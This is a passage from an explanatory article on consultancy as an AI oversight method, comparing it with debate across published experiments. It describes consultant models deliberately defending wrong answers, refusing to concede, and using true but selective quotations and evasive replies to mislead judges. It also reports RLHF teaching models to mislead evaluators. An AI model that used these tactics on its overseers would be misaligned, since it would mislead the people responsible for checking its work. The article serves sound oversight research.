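# Consultancy in AI oversight: one model proposes answers and a human judge questions them, sends them back or accepts them

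## What consultancy is and the problem it addresses

Consultancy is a way of overseeing an AI system that knows more than its overseer. One model, the consultant, gives an answer and argues for it. A person or a weaker model, the judge, questions the consultant and then decides whether to accept the answer. Researchers introduced consultancy in 2023 to compare it with debate, in which two models argue against each other. Consultancy also fairly closely resembles what happens when someone asks a chatbot a hard question and has to decide what to do with the reply.

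Judging is difficult because the judge often could not have produced the answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the examples of derivations with many steps and audits of long schedules, where reading the argument does not by itself tell a user whether to accept its conclusion. Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, since an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports on a study of 416 people by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute. Participants who checked an AI's answers on their own reached the right verdict 62.5% of the time, and they noticed only 36.7% of the AI's wrong answers.

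In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser asks a model for a conference schedule, and the model returns one that it claims has no conflicts. They define this to mean that every session fits the recorded availability of its speakers and its room, and that no two overlapping sessions share a speaker or a room. Any one pair of entries is easy to check. If Lee is listed as keynote speaker from 10:00 to 10:30 and as a panelist from 10:15 to 10:45, anyone who compares the two entries can see that the claim is false. Finding that pair is hard, because a conference with 60 sessions has 1,770 pairs of sessions and the organiser has one afternoon. One conflicting pair is enough to reject the schedule, but an organiser who checks twenty pairs and finds no conflict still has 1,750 unchecked.

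### Overseeing a more capable system

Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker overseer can accurately supervise a more capable AI system. Researchers also use the term for the methods meant to solve it. "Scalable" means that supervision must keep working as models improve. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with much material that is out of date, debunked or uninformed. The problem is whether a group of people without medical training could get only sound advice from the model, with no doctor to ask and no medical literature to consult.

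To study this, experimenters need a gap between consultant and judge, and they need to know the right answers so that they can mark the judge's decisions. A common way to create the gap is information asymmetry, in which the consultant can read a source that the judge cannot. This would be the conference organiser's situation if the model could open the speakers' calendars and the organiser could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that averaged 27,700 characters long. The consultant had the whole story, while the judge had only the question, two possible answers, the consultant's arguments and any short quotations the consultant chose to reveal. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help.

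The consultant can also be more skilled than the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave both the same questions in mathematics, logic and other subjects, with no hidden source, and used a weaker model as the judge in most comparisons. They regard hiding documents from the judge as an artificial handicap, because in the long run very capable systems are likely to have an advantage over people in reasoning and factual knowledge as well as in access to text.

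The usual measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final decision is correct. Suppose the organiser reviews ten schedules, six sound and four faulty, and accepts five of the sound ones and rejects three of the faulty ones. Eight of the ten decisions are correct, so accuracy is 80%. The stronger model's help has improved accuracy only if this figure is higher than under what experimenters call direct answering, in which the judge decides without that help. Here, the organiser would review the schedules with nobody to question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a language-model judge with no adviser answered questions about stories it could not see. It chose the right answer 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

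### Human feedback and debate

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in mind. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the core method. People compare pairs of short segments of a system's behaviour, a second network learns from the comparisons to predict which behaviour people prefer, and the system adjusts its behaviour to score well on that prediction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for language models. Developers train a model to follow instructions, use people's preferences between answers to train a reward model that gives any text a single score, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Developers now also use other methods to finish a model, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and other tasks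 with verifiable answers. If the people comparing answers cannot tell a right one from a convincing wrong one, RLHF rewards convincing answers, whether or not they are right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF made models better at persuading evaluators who had a few minutes per answer, but not at doing the task.

Debate tries to help the human judge by adding an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two models each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport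 will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once Alice, who has a reason to look for it, has raised it. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting. In consultancy, a consultant recommending Bali has no reason to mention the passport and there is no opponent to raise it, so the judge has to think of asking about it.

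### Where consultancy came from

Michael and colleagues wanted to measure how much the opponent in a debate contributes. They started collecting debates in February 2023, and in June they developed a version without the opponent, which they named consultancy. The judge sees two answers, one right and one wrong, and talks to a single expert, the consultant, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one and makes the best case for whichever answer is assigned. The consultants were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, or, in a separate condition, the language model GPT-4. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

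In a debate, one side always defends the wrong answer, so a judge who knows nothing else starts at even odds. The even split gives the judge of a consultancy the same starting point. It also makes consultancy what Michael and colleagues call a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which a non-expert has to give feedback to an expert who may be trying to mislead. They acknowledge that consultancy imitates RLHF imperfectly. A model trained with RLHF may be right much more than half the time, and if it misleads people, it does so as a side effect of training, whereas a consultant defending the wrong answer is instructed to mislead.

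Later experiments mostly kept the design. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one, and took the average:

judge accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the right answer + accuracy when it defends the wrong answer)

In assigned consultancy, the consultant is told which answer to defend. A judge who always agrees scores 100% when that answer is correct and 0% when it is wrong, for an average of 50%. Always agreeing with a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten would score 90%. Assigned consultancy is therefore a rather easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The assigned version is still used, however. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI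 Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 defend one of two opposing statements about scientific and technological developments that few lay people know well. They list five earlier studies with the same kind of consultant.

### Two forms under one name

In assigned consultancy, the judge asks questions and the consultant replies, but the consultant keeps defending the answer it started with, however badly the questioning goes. People do not use chatbots like this. An organiser who notices Lee's clash will normally tell the model, which will move the panel to 11:00 and present a new schedule. This is a revision loop, a form of consultancy in which the judge may send an answer back and the consultant may change it.

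The difference affects what the judge can infer. When the judge has two answers and one of them is right, good evidence against one is good evidence for the other. In a revision loop, evidence against the current schedule shows only that this schedule is wrong. The next version may have a new error, such as putting a session in a room that is already taken at 11:00. The organiser's earlier checks still cover only the entries that the model didn't change. Each objection also reveals something to the consultant about what the judge checks. If the model fixed only the faults the organiser noticed, the organiser would end up accepting a schedule that still has conflicts.

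Most of the evidence on consultancy concerns the fixed-answer form, and even research that starts from everyday use tends to keep the answer fixed. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy, but in their mathematical treatment the schedule cannot change during a review, and a revised schedule starts a new review. An early experiment by Bowman and colleagues came closer to ordinary conversation. Participants could question an unreliable assistant in any way they liked, about exam questions and about stories they had five minutes to read, and nobody told the assistant which answer to defend. They did better than either the assistant alone or they themselves had done unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and concluded that participants who knew things the model did not had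 probably contributed to the gain, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The questions were also multiple choice, so the task was still quite different from sending a schedule back for repair.

The even split also differs from ordinary use, where the model is, as Recchia and colleagues told their participants, "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Take a hypothetical judge who accepts 80% of right answers (true acceptance) and 30% of wrong ones (false acceptance). If the consultant is right on 50 questions out of 100, the judge accepts 40 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so about 73% of the accepted answers are right. If the consultant is right on 90 out of 100, the judge accepts 72 right answers and 3 wrong ones, so 96% are right. The judge is equally discerning in both cases. The improvement comes entirely from the consultant's accuracy, which the judge may be unable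 to know on questions that only the consultant can answer. The false acceptance rate may also change if the consultant becomes more persuasive or gets several attempts. A judge's acceptance can therefore be strong or weak evidence that an answer is right, depending on the consultant, the checks and the rules of the exchange.

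## How a session runs and what the judge's questions add

In assigned consultancy, as Khan and colleagues ran it, a session starts with a question about a story and two candidate answers. The consultant is instructed to defend one of the answers, and only the consultant can read the story.

The consultant opens with an argument of at most 300 words, including quotations from the story. The judge then asks two questions, one at a time, and the consultant replies to each. That makes three rounds, after which the judge decides. In a single-round session the judge asks no questions, because the consultant never gets to reply.

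Khan and colleagues asked their human judges to divide 100% between the two answers in steps of five points. Judges could give an answer at most 95% and could not choose 50%. The answer with the higher figure counted as their decision. A judge at 55% and a judge at 95% have made the same decision, but with different confidence, so researchers can check whether judges' confidence matches their accuracy.

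Before each argument, the consultant writes out a plan that the judge never sees. Khan and colleagues told it to restate the answer it was defending, remind itself not to concede, plan the argument and choose the best quotations. When the judge asked a question, it had to work out how to reply "in a way that most supports your argument". The reminder not to concede was there because models trained to be honest often gave in when they had to defend a wrong answer. If the consultant gives in, the judge can score well without judging anything. Kenton and colleagues also kept the consultant's reasoning private. The judge therefore sees only the finished argument, not the passages the consultant considered and left out.

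### What a verified quotation establishes

Without a check on quotations, a consultant with the wrong answer could make up a different story. To prevent this, Khan and colleagues used a simple program that searches the story for the consultant's quoted words, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It labels the quotation verified if it finds them and unverified if it does not. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

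A verified label shows only that these words occur in this order somewhere in the story, not who says them, whether they are true within the story or whether they are relevant to the question. A match can start in the middle of a sentence, so "the captain was dead" would pass even if the full sentence were "Nobody believed the captain was dead." Because the program ignores punctuation, a character's question can be quoted as a statement and still pass. Another passage may also contradict the verified quotations, however many the consultant provides. An unverified label doesn't prove dishonesty, since one wrong word in an otherwise fair quotation can cause it.

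Khan and colleagues tested the effect of removing the quotation tool, with GPT-4-Turbo as both consultant and judge. Judge accuracy fell when consultants could argue but not quote, because lying became easier. Accuracy was highest when they could quote but not argue, which suggests that the prose around the quotations mostly helped consultants with the wrong answer. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In tests on debates, model judges gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones until the researchers rewrote their instructions.

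### An invented exchange

Suppose the question is why Orrin, the cook on a moon base, refuses to board the rescue ship. Answer A is that he fears arrest on Earth. Answer B is that he promised to look after an injured engineer. B is right, but the consultant has to defend A.

The consultant argues that Orrin is a wanted man and quotes him as saying, "They have a warrant with my name on it." The tool verifies the quotation. The judge asks, "When does Orrin say this, and is he explaining why he is staying?" The consultant replies that he says it to a bunkmate in the opening pages, months before the ship arrives, and adds that a fear like that does not fade. The judge can now see that the argument is weaker, because the quotation shows only that Orrin once had a reason to avoid Earth. However, the tool checks only the words of a quotation, not where they occur, so it would not have caught the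 consultant if it had falsely claimed that Orrin says this as the ship lands.

Next, the judge asks, "What reason does Orrin himself give the rescue crew?" In the story, he tells them that he promised the engineer he would stay until she could walk. The consultant replies that Orrin is a guarded man whose behaviour reveals more than his words, and quotes the line "He would not look at the uniforms." The tool verifies this quote too, but the quote doesn't answer the question. The judge settles on 35% for A and 65% for B.

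How much should the evasion count? That depends on how often a consultant with the right answer would also have failed to produce Orrin's reason. Many stories never state a character's motive, so an honest consultant may have nothing to quote. Suppose that consultants fail to answer a question like this 80% of the time when they are defending a wrong answer and 40% of the time when they are defending a right one. For a judge who starts at even odds, the failure lowers the probability of the consultant's answer to

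0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 33%

If both rates were 80%, the probability would stay at 50% and the question would have been wasted. The judge rarely knows either rate.

One session that Khan and colleagues published has the same difficulty. The question was how a fictional agency prevents crime, and the wrong answer involved brain implants. The questioner, a model, asked twice for evidence that ruled implants out. Both times the consultant replied that the story lists the agency's methods and never mentions implants. This was true, and the human judge accepted the consultant's answer with 95% confidence. But a consultant hiding a passage about implants could have given the same reply.

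### Variants of the session

Not every session has a fixed length or starts with the consultant. In the original design by Michael and colleagues, the judge goes first, giving an initial probability and any first thoughts, and then decides after each reply whether to continue. To discourage endless questioning, the researchers scored judges by the formula

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

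A judge who stops immediately at 50% confidence scores −1. A judge who continues three times and ends at 95% confidence in an answer scores about −0.2 if that answer is right and −4.5 if it is wrong. Judges working with human consultants took 4.0 rounds on average.

Someone other than the judge can ask the questions. Khan and colleagues ran two versions with human judges. The judge asked the questions in interactive consultancy, while in static consultancy GPT-4-Turbo asked them and the judge read the finished transcript. When a model is the judge, a model usually asks the questions too.

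Some researchers leave out the judge's questions. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this version "propaganda". The judge reads one argument for one answer and gives a probability. They compared it with four versions of consultancy, in which either the judge or the consultant spoke first and the session lasted two or four turns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also describes consultancy without questions, along with a "double" form in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer, as in a debate, but neither side responds to the other.

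### Whether questioning helps

A clean test would give judges the same opening argument and let only some of them ask questions. Khan and colleagues came close to this, but not for consultancy, where both the static and interactive versions contain questions. They found no significant difference between the two versions among 21 human judges and 47 questions, which shows only that it made little difference whether a person or the model questioned the consultant. This is a little surprising, because the researchers had the impression that people asked more pointed questions.

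In debate, human judges were equally accurate whether or not the sessions included questions, and model judges did slightly worse when a model questioned the debaters. These results may not apply to consultancy, where no opponent raises the points that a judge fails to ask about.

The evidence on extra rounds is mixed. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the consultant and language models as judges, and accuracy rose as the rounds went on. Consultants became less persuasive whether they defended the right answer or the wrong one, but accuracy can still rise if judges' acceptance of wrong answers falls more than their acceptance of right ones. The researchers suspect that repeated questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant. But each extra round also adds an argument and usually more quotations, so the extra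 evidence could explain the gain.

Kenton and colleagues cut sessions from three turns to one and found no significant effect on consultancy. Their study used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the consultant and covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. They describe the finding as consistent with that of Khan and colleagues, but the two studies agree only on debate, not on consultancy. The difference may have to do with the tasks. Khan and colleagues' judges knew only what the consultant told them about the story, whereas in six of Kenton and colleagues' nine tasks the judge had the same information as the consultant and so had less to ask for. The experiments also covered different session lengths, one to three turns for Kenton and colleagues and up to six rounds for Khan and colleagues.

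Judges of human consultants gained very little from each round. Michael and colleagues measured the gain by how much the probability judges gave to the right answer rose, on a scale where going from even odds to certainty is worth one bit. The gain was 0.01 bits per round, compared with 0.09 in debates between people. The average score was −1.24, worse than the −1 a judge would get for saying 50% and stopping. The penalty for continuing accounts for only about 0.2 of that. Most of these judges picked the right answer, but confident mistakes lowered the average score a lot.

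Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues got the most negative result. They used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 as the stronger models. They measured how much better a model scores with the judge when it defends the right answer than when it defends the wrong one, where 0 means no advantage and 2 is the maximum. The advantage was 1.229 when the judge read a single argument and between 0.283 and 0.367 when it could ask questions. It was slightly smaller with four turns than with two, whoever spoke first. They conclude that the exchange itself makes the judge easier to manipulate, at least when the judge is GPT-4o mini.

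Questioning may not account for all of this large gap, because the two conditions used different instructions. The researchers told the consultant that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct and that its only aim was to convince the judge. The model that wrote a single argument was given debate instructions, under which it had to find a plausible reading of the problem that would make its answer right. The consultant therefore had more licence to mislead, as well as more opportunities. The judge could also often solve the problems without help, scoring 1.235 when it answered alone. Unlike in tasks where the judge has not read the story, the consultant had little to teach the judge here and many chances to talk it out of a right answer.

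GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini are several generations old. Newer models may be better both at asking questions and at evading them, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

### More recent tests with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people questioned a GPT-4o consultant about COVID-19 claims. Participants first judged a claim true or false. They then read the consultant's opening argument, asked questions, read the replies and a final statement, and judged the claim again. Over 448 sessions, accuracy was 61.4% before the session and 60.0% after it, so the consultant did not improve accuracy overall even though participants could question it. Because all participants in the consultancies could ask questions, the experiment does not show whether they would have done worse without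 being able to ask any.

The same gap remains in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, whose consultant was the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Human accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers appear to have generated the sessions in advance. If so, participants read a transcript and could not ask about their own doubts. Neither experiment separates the effect of the questions from the effect of hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time.

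Judges' errors suggest why their questions achieve so little. Khan and colleagues read every consultancy in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, and in 74% of them the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending that answer. Michael and colleagues found the same problem in 52% of the mistakes judges made with human consultants. They also describe cases in which careful questioning did bring out the decisive passage, but this requires the judge to guess what kind of passage might exist in a story they have not read.

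People who use chatbots for unfamiliar material have this problem too. *JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of tools for reading court judgments, included a small exploratory test of conversational AI. One participant "did not know what to ask" and had no idea which points in the case were important. Another could ask useful questions only after working through a document about that kind of case. Participants found the chatbot helpful once they had a specific question, but they still had to decide what mattered and check the replies against the judgment.

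Alternatively, a second consultant that knows more than the judge can do the probing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants who disagree discuss their answers with each other, either cooperatively or as opponents. Judges generally did better after reading such an exchange than after reading two separate cases, except with one pair of models on a multiple-choice test. On their own, the judges answered only 11–26% of the questions correctly, and the consultants were far more accurate. This setup requires a second consultant and doesn't test the judge's own questions.

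## How accurate judges are when the consultant is assigned its answer

Experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time so that, as in a debate, an expert's support for an answer gives the judge no evidence that it is correct. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is therefore right only half the time, so high accuracy can't come from trust alone.

The judge's rates of true acceptance (of right answers) and false acceptance (of wrong ones) show why. With two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other. When the consultant is right in half the sessions,

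judge accuracy = ½ × true acceptance + ½ × (1 − false acceptance)

which is the same as

judge accuracy = ½ + ½ × (true acceptance − false acceptance)

A judge who always believes the consultant accepts every right answer and every wrong one, so accuracy is exactly 50%. A judge who never believes the consultant also scores 50%, and so does one who accepts 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Accuracy rises above 50% only if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The 74% that Michael and colleagues reported for human consultants means that judges accepted right answers about 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

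The same design makes consultancy easy to beat. In half the sessions, the only party who has read the story argues for the wrong answer, and nobody presents the evidence for the right one. In a debate, one side always presents that evidence, so judges may do better even if the debaters never expose a flaw in each other's arguments. Kenton and colleagues would count it as stronger evidence for debate if judges did significantly better with debate than with direct answering.

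### Results from 2023 and 2024

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, 19 people at New York University served as both experts and judges. The researchers let a consultant write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so that judges would see as much text per round as in a debate. Judges chose to continue consultancies for longer, and debates were 68% as long and used 61% as much quoted evidence. Judges therefore read more in consultancies, but they were right less often (74% of the time, against 84% in debates). The researchers acknowledge that they did not control the conditions perfectly, because they added consultancy partway through.

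Khan and colleagues ran a larger trial with language models as the experts. In its final phase, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions and were right in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates. The difference was significant both when a model questioned the consultant (p = 0.001) and, more narrowly, when the human judge did (p = 0.048). In a separate test on 24 other questions, people who saw no arguments scored 60%. The researchers had earlier run several smaller experiments with different models, instructions and argument lengths, and judges were more accurate with debate in every one that included both methods.

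Language-model judges gained much less from consultancy than people did. Their accuracy was 48% with no help, 54% with a consultant, 76% with a debate, and 92.5% when they could read the story themselves. Using a more capable model as the judge clearly raised accuracy in debates but hardly changed it in consultancies.

The human judges' stated confidence was also more useful in debates than in consultancies. A judge is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Khan and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. Judges scored better in debates, where they tended to be underconfident. Good calibration helps an overseer set aside doubtful cases. In debates where the judge asked no questions, dropping all judgements below 75% confidence left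 65% of the test questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. At every cut-off, the remaining judgements were less accurate in consultancies than in debates. Model judges were overconfident, especially in consultancies, so even their most confident decisions there were not very accurate.

Taking the majority of several judgements of the same session improves accuracy if the errors are random. With a model judge, this raised accuracy in debates by 4 points but lowered it in consultancies by up to half a point, which suggests that consultants consistently misled the judge. Combining the judgements of different people raised accuracy in both. People varied widely in how well they resisted a consultant defending a wrong answer, so their mistakes probably overlapped less than the model's did across repeated judgements.

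All of these results concern questions about stories that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of nine tasks. Three had a text hidden from the judge, five had no hidden text and included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one used questions with images. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the consultant.

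Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of task, but both methods compared less favourably with direct answering. When the text was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with a debate than alone. Judges did best when they were given the text. On tasks without a hidden text, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than it had alone. Consultancy was less accurate than debate on these tasks, so Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with a consultant than alone. On the questions with images, consultancy was significantly worse than every other method, including direct answering. A judge that can often work out the answer alone can lose accuracy by listening to a consultant that is wrong half the time.

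### What happens when consultants become more persuasive

For oversight to keep working as models improve, judges should not become less accurate when the consultant gets better at arguing for its assigned answer. Khan and colleagues tested this without training new models. The consultant wrote several versions of each argument, up to 16 in the main trials, and another model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Like the judge, this model could not read the story, so it chose arguments by how convincing they looked without it. Some consultants also revised their arguments after reading a critique.

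Judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, with persuasiveness measured by how often the judge accepted their answers. Selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that models trained with human feedback already argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, so selection has more room to improve arguments for wrong answers. In debates, selection helped debaters with the right answer more, and accuracy rose.

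Part of the decline is arithmetic. Call the share of sessions in which the judge accepts the consultant's answer the win rate:

win rate = ½ × (true acceptance + false acceptance)

True acceptance cannot exceed 100%. Once the win rate is above 50%, any further acceptances have to include wrong answers at some point, and it follows that

judge accuracy ≤ 150% − win rate

The consultant is assigned the right answer in half its sessions and a wrong one in the other half, so if it wins 80% of them, judge accuracy can be at most 70%. If it wins them all, accuracy must be 50%. Debate has no such limit, because one side's win is the other's loss. At a consultant win rate of 60%, though, the limit is still 90%, so accuracy could have risen if selection had mainly improved the arguments for right answers. The fall in accuracy is therefore a finding about these consultants and not only a consequence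 of the even split.

Two other comparisons also suggest that judges' accuracy depends on how persuasive the consultant is. Michael and colleagues found no difference in judges' accuracy between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 was the expert. Replacing GPT-4 with people, who were more skilled at arguing, made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Khan and colleagues also had people judge versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 as consultants. Both were less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo, and judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant defended a right or a wrong answer.

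This evidence is consistent, but all of it comes from one collection of story questions. Kenton and colleagues varied the strength of the debaters across their nine tasks and found that stronger debaters improved accuracy only modestly, but they did not vary the strength of the consultant. Picking the best of 16 drafts is also a much weaker way to optimize for persuasion than training a model to convince its judge.

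### People and Claude as judges in 2026

For their experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant, Carro and colleagues chose ten developments, such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. In one pair, about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

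Participants first said which of two general claims they believed, for instance that people have or have not built working supersonic aircraft. This let the researchers recruit both people who started with true beliefs about the subject and people who started with false ones. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and gave their confidence. After a session of three rounds, with each argument limited to 100 words, they answered the same question again. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody could carry over lessons from an earlier one.

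The study also used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge. The figures below are for the model answering without any belief assigned to it.

| Judge and method | Judgements | Right before | Right after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.25%) | 39 (48.75%) | 18 | 16 |
| People, debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 4 | 19 |
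| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 192 | 162 (84.4%) | 147 (76.6%) | 22 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 190 | 162 (85.3%) | 150 (78.9%) | 17 | 5 |

With human judges, the gain from debate was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028), and the small loss in consultancy was not (p = 1.0). These two results do not establish that debate is better than consultancy. That would require a direct test of the difference between the two methods, and Carro and colleagues report none with these judges.

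After the session, accuracy was 8.9 points higher in the debate group than in the consultancy group. A rough calculation from the study's counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +24 points, so the difference is not significant. Accuracy also improved by 18.8 points more in the debate group, with an interval of about 2 to 36 points by the same method. This interval just excludes zero, but only before any correction for the study's many other comparisons.

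The comparison of changes favours debate partly because the debate group started at 41.3%, against 51.25% for the consultancy group. In the debate group, 45 of 92 participants started with a false general belief, compared with 32 of 80 in the consultancy group, and those 45 did worse on the specific question than the 32 did (20% right against 37.5%). A group that starts below 50% can improve without learning anything, since accuracy in the debate group would have risen to about 50% if everyone had tossed a coin after the session. A second debate group of 89 people, whose final question was about a different aspect of the same topic, started at 50.6% and ended at 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

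The pattern of changed answers does not fit coin-tossing, however. In debates, 19 of the 54 people who were initially wrong changed their minds (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who were initially right (11%). In consultancies, 16 of the 39 who were initially wrong changed their minds (41%), as did 18 of the 41 who were initially right (44%). The consultant thus changed people's minds about as often when they were right as when they were wrong. This is better evidence of a difference between the methods than the final accuracies are, although the numbers are small.

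People's average confidence also rose, from 57% to 73% in consultancies, where accuracy did not improve, and from 58% to 68% in debates, where it did. Rahman and colleagues found something similar with claims about COVID-19. Both people who accepted the scientific consensus and sceptics judged the claims more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence grew about twice as much with a consultant as with a debate (20.0% against 9.9%).

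The advantage of debate disappeared when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Consultancy lowered its accuracy by 7.8 points (p = 0.041), and debate lowered it by 6.3 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Here the researchers did compare the two methods directly, and they found no significant difference in final accuracy. The model probably knew many of the facts from its training, and it was right about 85% of the time before it read anything. It therefore had little to gain from either method, much like the judges in Kenton and colleagues' tasks without a hidden text.

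To give the judges more to learn, the researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% for judges with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% for those with a false one. Both groups moved towards 50%, as one would expect of judges who tend to defer to a consultant that is right half the time. Average accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.5% to 48%. Debate moved judges slightly further towards their starting belief, which made them more accurate if that belief was true and less accurate if it was false. Instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a real belief, though, because the judges may have been following the instruction more than weighing evidence.

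The study tested consultancy with only one model judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% when it read debates, but the researchers did not run consultancies with it. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them. The study adds to earlier work by testing a much stronger consultant with no hidden text. Under those conditions, neither people nor the model judge tested became more accurate by listening to a single consultant.

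### Two consultants who work through a disagreement

Adding a second consultant ensures that the judge hears the case for another answer, and the two consultants can cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* tests a cooperative method on 620 cases in which two models independently gave different answers to a difficult exam question and one of them was right. In each of up to five turns, a consultant reads the other's argument, looks for the premise or step on which they differ (the "crux"), and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. In the debates used for comparison, both consultants had to keep defending their original answers.

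The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B. On average, they were right 62.1% of the time after a collaborative exchange and 57.0% of the time when the consultants argued for their answers without any contact with each other. They were right 49.2% of the time after a debate, in which the consultants attacked each other's arguments.

Collaboration's advantage over debate depended heavily on which models were the consultants. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, judges were 67.6% accurate after collaboration and 46.3% after debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they were 56.5% accurate after collaboration and 52.2% after debate, and separate arguments led to higher accuracy than either, at 59.3%.

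Whether collaboration or debate worked better also depended on the judge. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the researchers added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by how well they answered without help. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each set of questions, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a stronger judge can get useful information from an argument between opponents, while a weak one finds it easier to check an agreement. They tested only one pair of consultants and three judges, so this is weak evidence about how strong a judge must be for debate to work better.

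Ignoring the rare cases in which the judge rejects an agreed answer, accuracy under this method breaks down as follows:

judge accuracy ≈ P(consultants agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × P(the judge then picks the right answer)

The consultants agreed at least 96% of the time, so the second part had little effect. GPT-4o mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy was essentially the accuracy of the answers the consultants agreed on. When both chose the same wrong answer, the process was unlikely to catch it.

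A judge who always took the original answer of the stronger consultant in each pairing would have slightly outscored collaboration, since that model was right 64.6% of the time on average. This rule would have clearly beaten collaboration for GPT-4o and Claude and narrowly lost to it for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. The judge would need to know which model is better, but published test scores often give a fair idea. The researchers assume that the consultants are honestly looking for the truth, and accept that a dishonest model could defeat collaboration. So collaboration is better understood as a way for reliable advisers to correct each other than as a check on an adviser the judge has reason to distrust.

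### What carries over to a consultant that is usually right

An accuracy figure from assigned consultancy cannot simply be applied to a chatbot. If the consultant is right in a share *r* of cases, the general formula is

judge accuracy = *r* × true acceptance + (1 − *r*) × (1 − false acceptance)

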